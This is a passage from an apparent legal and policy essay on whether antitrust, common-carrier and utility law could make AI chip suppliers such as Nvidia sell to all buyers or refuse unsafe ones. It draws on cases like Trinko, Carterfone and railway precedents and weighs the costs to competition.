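Nvidia could plausibly count as a monopolist in merchant accelerators (AI chips sold to other companies), where its share is about 87%, but less easily if a court also counted in-house chips. In *Essential Digital Facilities* (Taladay, Guggenberger and colleagues, 2023), the competition lawyer John Taladay writes that American courts typically look for a share above 70% and almost never find monopoly power below 50%. The facility must also be essential, which one appeals court took to mean that its owner could eliminate competition in the market that depends on it. Nvidia could not eliminate competition among AI developers as a group, because Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic divides its training between TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs.

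It is also hard for a plaintiff to prove that competitors cannot duplicate the facility, because other chips are available. By Slawson's account, only three companies in 2023 designed GPUs good enough to train leading models efficiently, so a plaintiff would have had a better case then. The American developer in Order A could now buy its 50,000 accelerators from Google instead, though it might have to wait. A small cloud company whose customers insist on CUDA has a better argument, because it could lose most of its business even if it bought AMD's chips.

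#### Customers and competitors

The competitor element is the hardest to satisfy, because most companies that need Nvidia's chips are its customers. Intergraph, which built workstations around Intel's processors, was in a similar position. After a patent dispute between the two companies, Intel stopped giving Intergraph advance samples and technical information, which Intergraph called an essential facility. In *Intergraph v. Intel* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected the claim because Intergraph did not compete with Intel in processors, the market in which Intel had its power. The Federal Trade Commission brought its own case, and Intel agreed in 1999 not to withhold such information over patent disputes, though it could still do so for other legitimate business reasons.

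Nvidia competes with some of its customers. Slawson notes that in 2023 it was renting back servers from Microsoft, Google and Oracle and leasing them to AI developers at a premium. It has since promised to rent capacity from some of the AI cloud companies that buy its chips. If Nvidia uses that capacity for its own research, it is only their customer, but if it rents it out to others, it also competes with them. In that case, a cloud company could argue, as MCI did, that it depends on a competitor for something it needs.

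Nvidia's shareholdings are a weaker basis for a claim. Jing, who worked on the FTC's inquiry into the AI industry, notes that Nvidia has stakes in OpenAI, the cloud company CoreWeave and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Nvidia might favour these companies when chips are scarce, though Jing knows of no public evidence that it has. Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it has money in several competing developers. Refusals to deal fall under section 2 of the Sherman Act. Jing instead cites section 2 of the Clayton Act, which concerns price discrimination.

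Whether favouritism would be profitable depends on how scarce the chips are. Suppose Nvidia owned 5% of one developer and refused Order A because the buyer was that developer's rival. At about $37,000 for each B200, the order would bring in $1.85 billion and earn roughly $1.4 billion in gross profit at Nvidia's 75% margin. If the chips then went unsold, the favoured developer's value would have to rise by about $28 billion for Nvidia's 5% stake to make up the lost profit. But in a shortage, Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else at the same price and lose nothing. The refused buyer could not then show the sacrifice of profit that the *Facebook* test requires, even though a refusal does the most harm during a shortage.

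Google fits the competitor element better than Nvidia does. It sells TPUs to Anthropic, and OpenAI plans to buy them, while Google's Gemini models compete with both companies' products. But Google supplies only about a fifth of AI computing power, so it would be hard to call it a monopolist in chips. Nvidia has the market power but competes less with its customers, so neither company fits the whole test comfortably.

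#### Whether Nvidia could supply the chips

When factories cannot meet demand, Nvidia can supply one buyer only by making another wait. By contrast, a railroad bridge can usually carry another train, and AT&T could connect MCI without cutting off its other customers. The Seventh Circuit accepted that an owner may sometimes deny access because space is limited or the applicant is financially unsound. Nvidia could use the same reasoning to defend a delay or a smaller allocation, but it would have more trouble justifying why one solvent buyer got nothing while similar companies received deliveries every month.

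### Why the cases cannot support a duty to refuse

Plaintiffs who won these cases got access or compensation for losing it, and none of the courts ordered a monopolist to cut anyone off. Because the cases support a duty to provide access, they cannot by themselves establish a safety duty that would oblige Nvidia to refuse a buyer. Proving that Nvidia is more dominant would not help, because under the doctrine the argument for making it sell its chips gets stronger the harder they are to replace.

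The cases are more useful as a guide to the terms on which a supplier must sell. The railways in *Terminal Railroad* won access on just and reasonable terms, which left the bridge owners free to charge for it. Nvidia could likewise have a duty to sell and still ask for a safety certificate, as long as the requirement was reasonable and applied to every large developer, including OpenAI. If it asked only OpenAI's competitors, it would give them worse terms than a company it partly owns. This fairness requirement limits how a supplier may apply a safety condition, but lawmakers still need a separate reason to impose one.

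*Trinko* is a good argument for leaving the details to a regulator. Scalia agreed with the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda that judges should not order a company to deal with someone unless they can clearly explain the order and properly supervise it. When Verizon failed to fill its rivals' orders, New York's regulator made it report its performance daily. A judge could hardly supervise a company that closely, and would find it even harder to assess a developer's safety tests before each delivery of chips.

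In *Trinko*, regulators could order the company to share its network. Outside national-defence orders, no American agency has a comparable power over Nvidia. A new safety agency that could only block sales would not protect a buyer whom Nvidia had refused for commercial reasons, so it would give courts little reason to dismiss antitrust lawsuits over such refusals. If Congress wanted the agency to replace these lawsuits, it would have to let the agency order sales as well as block them.

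The cases suggest that the public has an interest in how a company runs something that others can't do without, but the interest in these cases was in competition. Danger is a separate reason for regulation, and it applies whether or not a company controls something essential. When Congress provided for safety rules on carrying explosives by rail in 1908, the rules covered railways in general, including those that had no share in the bridges at St. Louis. The reason for the rules was the danger of explosives, though control of a bridge might have made them easier to enforce there.

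### A refused buyer goes to court

Suppose Nvidia refuses Order A on safety grounds, and the developer sues it in an American court for three times its losses. The developer's chances of winning depend partly on whether Nvidia was free to fill the order.

#### When a statute required the refusal

If Congress had forbidden large deliveries to developers without a safety certificate, and this developer had none, Nvidia should win easily. The developer is a customer, so its claim would probably fail on the competitor element before the court considered safety. Even a rival would have a weak case, because the Seventh Circuit thought that a company should not ordinarily be liable under antitrust law for complying with its regulatory obligations. The Supreme Court had earlier protected an airline's owner in *Hughes Tool* (1973) because the federal aviation regulator had specifically authorised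 the disputed transactions.

The developer would do better to challenge the body that denied it the certificate, because that body would know its reasons and could reverse the decision. Nvidia would know only that the developer was not on a register.

If the statute required Nvidia to turn away any buyer that Nvidia considered unsafe, the decision would still largely be Nvidia's. AT&T failed to get antitrust immunity because the communications regulator had similarly left it to decide in the first instance whether to connect MCI. Making sales depend on whether the buyer has a certificate would leave much less room for a supplier's commercial interests to affect the decision.

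Congress might also want to preserve antitrust claims about other matters, such as prices or places in the queue. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 contained a clause preserving antitrust claims, so Verizon could not use the act to claim antitrust immunity. A similar clause in a chip law should make an exception for refusals to sell that the law requires, so that Nvidia does not have to choose between breaking the chip law and defending an antitrust suit.

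#### When Nvidia chose to refuse

Without such a statute, Nvidia might still refuse to sell because it decides that the developer does not meet Nvidia's own safety policy. If Nvidia had already accepted the order, the developer could sue for breach of contract, which would be a simpler claim. Otherwise, the developer would have to rely on antitrust law, and as an ordinary customer it would probably lose for the same reason Intergraph did.

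The developer would gain little by arguing that it competes with OpenAI, in which Nvidia has a stake. Under *Trinko*, a plaintiff who claims that a monopolist is extending its power into a second market must show a dangerous probability that the monopolist will take over that market too. A minority stake in one AI developer among several is weak evidence of that. Evidence that OpenAI had asked Nvidia to refuse to sell would support a different claim, about an agreement between companies.

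An American cloud company that competes with Nvidia's own rentals would have a better chance. Suppose Nvidia had supplied it for five years, then refused its next order at full price while selling the same chips to similar companies. These facts resemble *Aspen Skiing*, and the result might depend on whether safety was a valid business reason for the refusal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would make buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. That case involved an agreement among competitors, but it suggests Nvidia should not argue that the world would be safer with fewer cloud companies.

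Nvidia would do better to cite the risks to its own business. A customer involved in a disaster could damage Nvidia's reputation, expose it to lawsuits or lead Congress to restrict its sales. Under the strict *Facebook* test, any of these risks would probably be sufficient justification. Order B's Malaysian provider would also have to overcome a 1982 law that largely excludes antitrust claims about American exports that don't affect American commerce.

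AT&T's experience shows how a supplier could lose a case over a refusal to sell. AT&T said it had refused MCI connections partly because it believed they were against the public interest. The Seventh Circuit accepted that such a belief could be a defence if AT&T held it in good faith, had a reasonable basis for it in regulatory policy, and acted on "concrete, articulable concerns for the public interest". But AT&T had discussed "buying time" and limiting its competitors' ability to sell services in internal documents, and the jury did not believe its explanation. Nvidia could not simply rely on the same defence, because AT&T operated under a communications law that required it to consider the public interest. Nvidia would still need records showing that it refused sales for safety reasons. A written safety policy would help considerably if it had also excluded some companies Nvidia had invested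 in, but an email celebrating the loss of a rival could ruin the case.

European law gives suppliers less freedom to refuse sales and protects some customers as well as rivals. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court of Justice held that a dominant banana company could not cut off a regular Danish customer for promoting a competitor's bananas. If Nvidia cut off a long-standing European customer whose orders were ordinary, the customer might bring a similar claim. After *Hilti*, a court would ask why Nvidia had acted alone instead of going to the authorities. The claim would fail if European law itself required Nvidia to refuse the sale, because Article 102 covers only what companies do on their own initiative.

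Nvidia would therefore probably win a refusal-to-sell case in the United States and might lose one in Europe. American judges rarely order anyone to sell, so they could rule for Nvidia without agreeing with its safety policy. Nvidia can already refuse most unsafe buyers under current American law, but it is equally free to supply them, so supporters of safety duties need a new law.

### Hovenkamp's proposal and the sceptics

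American law could become stricter about refusals to deal. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Hovenkamp, 2022) argues that courts have wrongly applied one standard, which is nearly impossible to meet, to two different kinds of refusal. Hovenkamp imagines a company that has spent heavily on satellites and is the only seller of satellite internet. In a "primary" refusal, it won't let other companies use its satellites to sell competing internet access. In a "secondary" refusal, it sells internet access but blocks other companies' telephone apps so that customers have to use its own.

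Hovenkamp would generally leave primary refusals alone, because companies will invest less if they have to share the results with direct competitors. He would make an exception where another body of law, such as patent or regulatory law, denied the company the right to exclude rivals. He would judge secondary refusals under the rules for tying, which means making customers who want one product take another as well. The company would keep its satellite monopoly but could not use it to take over telephone calls. A plaintiff would have to show that the refusal had shut competitors out of an appreciable part of the second market.

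If AMD demanded to use Nvidia's chip designs, Nvidia's refusal would be primary, and Hovenkamp would usually allow it. If Nvidia refused to sell chips to cloud companies that competed with its own rentals, the refusal would be secondary. Excluding one small cloud company would hardly affect the market, but a pattern of such refusals might, and plaintiffs would no longer have to prove that Nvidia had given up profits. Dropping that requirement would close the gap that a chip shortage creates in present law, but it would also make a private safety policy riskier for Nvidia, especially if the policy happened to exclude many of its cloud rivals.

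Some contributors to Taladay and colleagues' collection doubt that courts should revive the duty to deal. Taladay compares the essential-facilities doctrine to a zombie and objects that it makes owners share property with companies that did not pay for it. Thomas Nachbar argues that the doctrine distracts courts from whether a company has behaved anticompetitively, and that access is better used as a remedy once they have found that it has. Bilal Sayyed would rather have the competition agencies publish guidelines for platforms. Nikolas Guggenberger answers that many of the usual objections, including the fear that courts could not administer the doctrine, are based on myths.

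Nachbar's objection applies less to Hovenkamp's proposal than to the older doctrine, because Hovenkamp would make plaintiffs prove that competitors had lost access to a real part of the market. The problem of remedies is harder to answer, and Hovenkamp accepts that secondary refusals can be more difficult to remedy than ordinary tying. A court can end many ties by ordering the company to sell the two products separately. To remedy a refusal to sell scarce chips, the court would have to decide how many the plaintiff gets, at what price, and whose order has to wait.

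Slawson would have regulators enforce "compute neutrality". A supplier would have to sell computing power so as to earn the most from computing power itself, without using it to choose the winners among AI developers. Taken literally, this rule would conflict with a safety duty, because a reckless developer with enough money would have as good a claim to chips as a careful one. Congress could avoid the conflict by requiring neutrality only among buyers with a valid safety certificate.

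## Common-carrier rules and the duty to serve everyone

Telephone companies have long had to serve everyone on fair terms and to refuse service in certain cases, and a chip law might give Nvidia both duties. Telephone companies, like railways and ferries, are common carriers, meaning businesses that must by law serve everyone.

American telephone companies owe these duties under the Communications Act of 1934. A carrier must provide service "upon reasonable request". Its charges and practices must be just and reasonable, and it must not discriminate unreasonably between customers or give anyone an undue preference. The act also requires carriers to publish their prices and terms in a document called a tariff, though the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), can now excuse them. The basic fine for knowing discrimination is only $6,000 per offence plus $300 a day, so damages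 claims and FCC orders are a greater threat to a large company.

The ban on discrimination covers only "like" services. Carriers may charge different rates for day and night calls, or for press and government messages. Under a similar rule, a chip supplier could probably require more of a buyer of 50,000 accelerators than of a buyer of 50, if it required the same of every large buyer.

### What makes a company a common carrier

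A company traditionally becomes a common carrier by offering its service to the public, whatever its market share. In *Wireless Internet Serv. Providers Ass'n v. FCC* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the current definition for telecommunications, under which a company is a carrier to the extent that it offers transmission for a fee "directly to the public". A village telephone company with 500 customers therefore qualifies, but a bank that runs a vast private network only for its own branches does not.

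Dominance can still affect how closely a regulator supervises a carrier. In the 1980s the FCC relaxed its rules for AT&T's smaller rivals because they had too little market power to overcharge customers. These rivals remained common carriers and still had to serve the public.

Essential-facilities law would probably not help the American developer in Order A, because the developer is Nvidia's customer and not its competitor. If Nvidia were a common carrier, the developer could demand service simply as a customer, without proving that Nvidia was a monopolist or that the refusal had harmed competition.

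Nvidia is not a common carrier. It sells goods, negotiates with large customers individually and decides whose orders to fill first. Market concentration alone would not make it a common carrier, so Congress would have to impose that status.

### When a carrier may refuse

English courts had settled by the 17th century that a carrier, an innkeeper or a roadside blacksmith could not turn customers away without good reason. Sitaraman, in *Deplatforming* (2023), traces the exceptions to this duty through four centuries of cases and finds them stable. The table lists the main exceptions, each with a possible equivalent for chips.

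| Ground for refusal | Traditional example | Possible equivalent for a chip sale |
|---|---|---|
| **No capacity** | The coach or inn is full | The supplier has allocated all its chips under a published rule |
| **No payment** | The traveller cannot pay the fare | The buyer cannot show that it has the money |
| **Danger to others** | A passenger is violent | The buyer lacks a required safety certificate |
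| **Illegal use** | A bookmaker uses a telegraph line for unlawful betting | The sale needs an export licence that nobody has obtained |

A carrier could sometimes refuse someone before any harm happened. In an 1835 steamboat case, Justice Joseph Story thought the crew could refuse a known or suspected thief. But a carrier could not exclude people for being disagreeable or unmannerly, or because it thought them immoral. It also could not favour its own affiliated businesses.

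In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission rejected a pipeline company's reason for accepting only large batches of oil. The company said small batches would mix with other customers' oil, but the commission found that the pipeline's owners also controlled its biggest shipper. A chip supplier might similarly set security requirements that only its favoured cloud companies could meet, so a regulator would need to check whether those requirements were necessary.

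### Three telephone rules that combine service and policing

#### Attaching devices to the network

In the 1960s, AT&T's tariff banned customers from connecting almost any device the telephone company had not supplied. Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, sold the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio. AT&T warned customers that it might cut off their service for using one.

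The FCC's 1968 *Carterfone* decision held that AT&T's ban on attaching outside devices to its telephone network was unreasonable and discriminatory. Customers could attach a device as long as it did not harm the network, though AT&T could still propose rules against harmful equipment. AT&T then required customers who attached their own devices to rent a protective connector from the telephone company. In the 1970s, the FCC replaced that requirement with a registration system, under which manufacturers showed that their devices met public technical standards.

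Harm to the network is therefore the ground for refusing a device. Under the FCC's rules, the telephone company can temporarily suspend the customer's service, but should warn them first if it can. If it has to act at once, it must promptly notify the customer, give them a chance to fix the problem and tell them that they can complain to the FCC.

Lawrence, writing as policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, reports in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* that the number of firms making telephone equipment nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. Lawrence also credits *Carterfone* with opening the way for answering machines, fax machines and computer modems. *Carterfone* probably wasn't the only cause, since electronics was growing quickly anyway. But the network survived the new devices, which suggests that AT&T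 had exaggerated the danger or that public standards dealt with it well enough.

#### Making wiretaps possible

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires carriers to build networks on which police can carry out surveillance under a court order or other legal authorisation. A carrier must be able to isolate the target's calls from everyone else's, and one of its employees must take part in switching on a wiretap at its premises. The police cannot dictate the design of the equipment, and a carrier that follows a recognised industry standard is presumed to comply. A court can fine a carrier up to $10,000 for each day it breaks the law.

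The carrier normally keeps serving a customer while the police listen, and does not judge whether the customer is dangerous. An equivalent for chips would be a duty to answer a court's questions about a buyer's deliveries without having to stop the deliveries.

Lawrence reports that the three biggest US mobile operators together receive thousands of requests a day from law enforcement, including requests for call logs and location data under other laws. Smaller operators also answer requests, so the system does not need a dominant carrier. Carriers can therefore cooperate on a large scale, but these figures don't measure how much crime this prevents.

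The system has also created a target for spies. In 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into the networks of several telephone companies and copied some information connected with court-ordered surveillance. Remote controls for accelerators would need protection against the same kind of attack.

#### Blocking robocalls

Robocalls are automated calls that usually play a recorded message, and many are scams. For years the FCC generally treated call blocking as an unreasonable practice, because a carrier had a duty to deliver calls. It now allows blocking in many cases and requires it in some.

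Each telephone provider must file a description of its measures against illegal robocalls in an FCC database. Since September 2021, carriers have had to refuse calls that come directly from a provider not listed there. They must also take reasonable steps to know the companies that send them traffic, much as banks must know their customers. These rules also cover internet telephone companies, although the FCC has never formally classified them as common carriers.

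The FCC can remove a provider from the database for a deficient filing or a failure to follow the rules. It first tells the provider what is wrong and gives it time, typically 14 days, to correct the problem or argue its case. If the FCC then removes the provider, other carriers have two business days to stop accepting its calls. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 providers.

Carriers that neglect their checks can also face fines. Lingo Telecom agreed in 2024 to pay $1 million after it carried calls that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice and discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. Lingo had vouched for the calls' false caller ID without verifying it.

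The results are mixed. In July 2022 the FCC told carriers to stop carrying calls from one large car-warranty scam, and later reported a 99% fall in calls of that type. But the call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024. Some were welcome, such as appointment reminders, but there is no sign of a general decline in the total. Blocking seems to work much better against callers the FCC has already identified.

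BIS could adapt the robocall rules to chip resellers by keeping a register of server makers, distributors and resellers. No supplier could ship to a company that BIS had removed. If Nvidia had reported its ban on Megaspeed and BIS had then removed Megaspeed from such a register, every registered seller would have had to stop supplying it within days. The Commerce Department's Entity List already works somewhat like this, but a company can trade until the department adds it, whereas a register would require the company to qualify first.

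### How a supplier could refuse fairly

Under all three rules, public authorities set the grounds on which carriers refuse or cooperate, and someone other than the carrier can review the decision. Sitaraman concludes that at least some public governance of refusals is probably essential, especially where a private company could abuse its power. Nvidia's approved-buyer list, with its unpublished criteria, lacks these safeguards.

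Federal gambling law is an even closer model for a chip sale. When a law enforcement agency notifies a carrier in writing that a customer is using its line for illegal gambling, the carrier must give the customer reasonable notice and then cut off service. A carrier that complies is not liable for damages, and the customer can ask a court or regulator to restore the line. This is a better use of immunity than protecting a company merely for reporting a suspicion, because the carrier is protected only if it acts on the agency's notice.

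A chip law could adapt these procedures as follows:

1. The law lists the permitted grounds for refusal, such as a missing safety certificate, a missing export licence or specific evidence of diversion.
2. A supplier that refuses an order tells the buyer the ground in writing within 10 working days and sends a copy to the regulator.
3. The buyer has 30 days to correct the problem and keeps its place in the queue.
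4. The buyer can appeal to the regulator, which must decide within another 30 days and can order the supplier to sell.
5. A supplier with evidence of imminent diversion can stop a delivery immediately, but the stop expires after 14 days unless the regulator extends it.

If the developer in Order A applies with an outside safety evaluation that is two months out of date, Nvidia has to refuse, but the developer can get a new one and keep its place. If Nvidia refuses again after the regulator has issued a certificate, the developer can appeal without proving an antitrust violation. The regulator can also compare refusals across buyers to see whether Nvidia is stricter with the competitors of companies it has invested in.

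Notice is riskier in Order B. If the Malaysian provider is a front for smugglers, a detailed explanation would show its owners which documents to forge next time. Banks face the same problem and are not allowed to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report. A supplier could tell Order B's buyer only the general reason, "evidence of diversion", while an independent reviewer examined the details.

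Secrecy of this kind can easily go too far. Sitaraman notes that travellers who challenge their place on the US government's no-fly list may not learn all the reasons for it and do not get a live hearing. The government may not tell them afterwards whether they are still on it. An honest Malaysian company could be in a similar position, so the reviewer should be able to lift the refusal.

The law should also distinguish between refusing an order and banning a buyer. In 1897 a federal court in Kentucky accepted that the Post Office could refuse to carry fraudulent material for an alleged lottery operator, but held that it could not cut off all his mail without due process. A missing document may justify delaying one shipment of chips. A ban on all future purchases could destroy a cloud company, so a supplier should need stronger evidence to impose one and should give the company a way to regain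 access.

### Where the analogy breaks down

#### A chip is a product, not a continuing service

Unlike a telephone company, which can suspend a customer's line and restore it later, Nvidia cannot disable a chip it has sold. It would therefore have to do nearly all its checking before delivery, and would have more reason than a carrier to delay a doubtful sale.

Cloud computing fits the model much better. In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) argue that computing power is easy to meter and that providers can offer everyone the same neutral service. They object to cloud companies deciding for themselves whom to cut off, as Amazon did in January 2021 when it suspended the social network Parler for failing to remove incitement to violence. Under a common-carrier rule, Amazon might still have been able to suspend Parler, but it would have needed a published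 ground for doing so and would have had to defend its decision to a regulator.

#### Who gets the chips when there are too few

A duty to serve everyone does not settle who waits when demand exceeds supply. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 accelerators to sell in a quarter and certified buyers order 160,000. If it cuts every order by the same proportion, each buyer gets 62.5% of what it asked for:

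- Order A: 50,000 × 0.625 = 31,250 chips
- Order B: 5,000 × 0.625 = 3,125 chips

Buyers would soon learn to exaggerate their needs. If everyone except Order B's provider doubled its order, total orders would rise to 315,000 and the provider would get only about 1,600 chips, or 32% of what it needed. Serving buyers first come, first served would reward those who ordered years ahead, and an auction would favour the richest.

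When American railways had too few wagons for coal, they divided them among the mines according to each mine's capacity. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a railway include in this division the wagons it used for its own fuel. A chip regulator could likewise base each buyer's share of scarce chips on the electricity available at its data centre, which is harder to exaggerate than an order. It could also count the chips a supplier keeps for itself. That would matter most for Google, which uses many of its own TPUs and sells others to its competitors.

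#### Resale

Telephone regulation generally favours resale. In 1976 the FCC struck down carriers' restrictions on reselling certain leased lines because resale put pressure on prices. An unrestricted right to resell AI chips would make screening much less effective, because a certified buyer could pass its chips to someone who would never be certified. A chip law would have to allow a ban on resale to uncertified buyers while still letting certified companies sell their old chips to each other.

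### The Sixth Circuit and the need for a statute

An American agency would struggle to impose common-carrier duties on chip suppliers under existing law. Net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, show how such an attempt can fail. The FCC classified broadband providers as common carriers in 2015, reversed itself in 2018 and restored the classification in 2024. An appeals court upheld both the 2015 and the 2018 orders because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

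The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* (2024). On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit decided for itself what the Communications Act meant and set aside the latest order. It held that broadband providers offer an "information service", which lets people acquire, store and use data, and that the FCC therefore could not regulate them as carriers. The law firm Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* notes that, because the court had settled the meaning of the statute, it did not decide whether so major a policy needed especially clear permission from Congress. Judges who had put the order on hold in August 2024 thought such permission was probably needed.

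Chips would be an even harder case for the FCC, because the act defines telecommunications as sending a user's information "without change in the form or content", and the purpose of an accelerator is to transform data. BIS could not regulate domestic sales such as Order A instead, because its powers concern exports and related transfers.

The ruling does not prevent Congress from creating the duty, but the statute would have to name the companies covered, the grounds for refusal and the body that hears appeals, and say whether that body can order a sale. It should also let the regulator relax the rules. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that the FCC could not excuse even AT&T's smaller rivals from filing tariffs, and Congress did not give the FCC that power until 1996.

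### Should AI chips be regulated like a utility?

Utility regulation goes further than common carriage. Besides guaranteeing access, the government may control prices, quality and the other businesses a company can enter. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue for several of these tools across the AI supply chain, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. They prefer rules made in advance because antitrust cases can take years, during which a dominant company may reshape the market. AI companies may also hesitate to sue a supplier they depend on.

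Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that chip designers and factories could be required to serve customers equally, at least until factories can make enough chips. They recognise that unequal treatment is hard to detect. A regulator may have to audit prices and delivery dates or rely on complaints from customers who fear losing their supply. A rule that keeps a company out of its customers' business is easier to enforce. A 1906 law, for instance, barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest. A comparable rule for chips might bar Nvidia from owning shares in the AI developers it supplies. It would affect Google much more, because Google might have to separate its TPU business from the one that develops Gemini.

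Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute the case for utility regulation in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review's online companion. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. They argue that AI models don't fit this description because other developers can match a leading model about six months later at a fraction of the cost. Even if AI became a natural monopoly, they would not regulate it as a utility for now. Such regulation typically has officials set quality standards or choose among companies' plans, but leading experts disagree about how AI will develop. Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make large bets and see which succeed. They also think a period of high profits can encourage innovation, much as a patent does.

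This is a strong argument against having officials design the next accelerator or limit its designer's profit. It is weaker against a rule that Nvidia must treat similar buyers alike, since Nvidia could still charge high prices and design whatever it wanted. Goldstein and Salib also limit their argument to AI models. They accept that the chip market is much more concentrated and take no position on how long that will last, though they mention AMD, Intel and Google as challengers. The two sides therefore disagree less about chips than about models.

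McNish's *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* (2025) gives a five-part test for whether to regulate something as a utility: large economies of scale or network effects, little difference between competing products, a part of the business that can be separated from the rest, a monopoly that has already lasted some time, and an important social purpose. AI chips would probably fail this test. Chip design does have economies of scale, because a company spreads its design costs over every chip it sells. Nvidia's lead has lasted for years, and AI safety could be the social purpose. But Nvidia's GPUs differ from Google's TPUs in software and price, and Nvidia's chips, software and networking are hard to separate because the company designs them to work together.

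TSMC's production lines come closer to passing the test for common-carrier rules, because they serve competing designers and TSMC already runs them separately from chip design. Equal access to them could help a new designer enter the market. A duty to serve may therefore fit best there, but TSMC cannot see who will use the chips, so it may be one of the companies least able to screen buyers.

A temporary equal-service rule for accelerators would be easier to justify than full utility regulation. Narechania and Sitaraman tie their proposal to the chip shortage, and a law could end the duty once certified buyers no longer had to wait for deliveries. The safety certificate requirement should remain after that, because a reckless developer is no safer when chips are plentiful.

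## Costs to competition

A law that makes Nvidia monitor its customers could leave Nvidia with fewer competitors. Nvidia can easily afford the paperwork, would learn a good deal about its customers from it, and would gain a new reason to turn some buyers away.

### Fixed costs and small companies

Suppose a law requires every chip supplier to keep a compliance team, audit its resellers and run location checks, at a cost of $50 million a year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is running at about $430 billion a year, so it would spend about 0.01% of those sales, or $4 on a $37,000 accelerator. A start-up with annual sales of $500 million would spend 10%, or $3,700 on a chip of the same price. Since the start-up probably has to undercut Nvidia to win customers away from Nvidia's CUDA software, the added cost could keep it out of the market.

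The example overstates the problem if much of the cost grows with sales. A start-up with 20 customers has fewer companies to check than Nvidia does, and it could hire an outside firm to check them. If only $5 million of the cost were fixed, that part would equal 1% of the start-up's sales.

Some of the best evidence on how such rules affect small suppliers comes from the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology vendors for EU visitors fell by 15% within a week. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration among the vendors rose by 17%. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Chip buyers might similarly prefer a supplier whose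 paperwork is already familiar to officials.

Small buyers have the same problem. A $200,000 outside safety evaluation would add nearly 11% to the price of 50 chips for a university, but only about 0.01% to the $1.85 billion price of Order A, the American developer's 50,000 chips. Exempting small orders would solve most of this problem, as long as the law counted all of a buyer's orders together.

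### What a supplier learns from screening

To pass a thorough check, a cloud company has to tell Nvidia who its tenants are, where its building is and how it will repay its lenders. Nvidia also rents out computing power, so its sales staff could use the list of tenants to find potential customers. Nvidia has reportedly already begun to demand such lists from young cloud companies, but those companies would find it harder to object if the law required the lists.

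Jing describes how a company that runs another's computing can learn a lot about that customer, including when it plans to train models and what its research priorities are. Jing's example is a $45 billion deal under which SpaceX supplies computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor of SpaceX's own AI business. A chip designer learns less, but the size and delivery date of an order would give it a rough idea of when a developer's next large model was coming.

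European regulators took a similar risk seriously after Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to many of Nvidia's competitors. *Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield, 2023) recounts that the European Commission feared these competitors would become reluctant to share sensitive information with Arm. Nvidia offered to keep Arm neutral, but the Commission found its promises inadequate and opened an in-depth investigation. Nvidia later abandoned the deal. The Commission was predicting a problem and had not found that Nvidia had misused anyone's information. But the same reluctance could also weaken screening, because customers who distrust Nvidia may give it vague answers that make smugglers harder to spot.

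The usual remedy is an information firewall, which keeps the staff who receive the information away from the staff who could exploit it. American telephone law has had a similar rule since 1996. A carrier that receives another carrier's confidential information to provide a service may use it only for that purpose, not for its own marketing. A chip law could copy the rule, but breaches would be hard to prove. If an Nvidia salesperson called a cloud company's biggest tenant, nobody outside Nvidia could tell whether the name had come from the compliance department. It would be safer for an independent screener to collect the tenant list and tell Nvidia only whether it may ship.

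### Favouritism

Nvidia has stakes in the AI developers OpenAI, xAI and Reflection AI and in CoreWeave, and has agreed to invest in Anthropic. It put $2 billion into CoreWeave in January 2026, and OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia the next month.

There is still no public evidence that Nvidia has supplied these companies ahead of others, but Jing argues that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require it to favour them. This claim is too strong, because American company directors have wide discretion over business decisions and favouritism could easily lose Nvidia money. A developer that saw OpenAI served first might place its next order with Google.

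*Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia acknowledged favouring customers it thinks will use its chips quickly. This seemingly neutral criterion discourages hoarding, but it also favours customers with finished buildings, and Nvidia's guarantees for the Ohio campus may help OpenAI get one. A safety requirement could have a similar bias. If Nvidia asked for two years of safety records, the established developers it has invested in could provide them, but a new competitor could not.

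Biased refusals would be hard to detect from refusal rates alone. Suppose Nvidia refused 2 of the 20 buyers in which it had a stake and 24 of the other 80. The gap between 10% and 30% could reflect bias, or the first group might contain more large companies with good records. A regulator would have to compare buyers with similar records, and there might be only a few.

Published criteria would help because a refused buyer could show that it had met them. Nvidia could still approve everyone and deliver to OpenAI first, so the regulator would also need delivery dates. An appeal would help a wrongly refused buyer, but the procedure adapted from common-carrier rules allows 10 working days and two 30-day periods, so the buyer could wait 74 days. That is more than a quarter of the time it takes the world's AI computing capacity to double.

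Google could also favour its own AI business by keeping its TPUs for itself. Slawson suggests looking for suppliers that keep putting more computing power into their own models after performance has levelled off, when they could have sold it at a good profit. Regulators could use this test only if developers shared their training results and the agency had staff who understood them.

### A government that needs Nvidia

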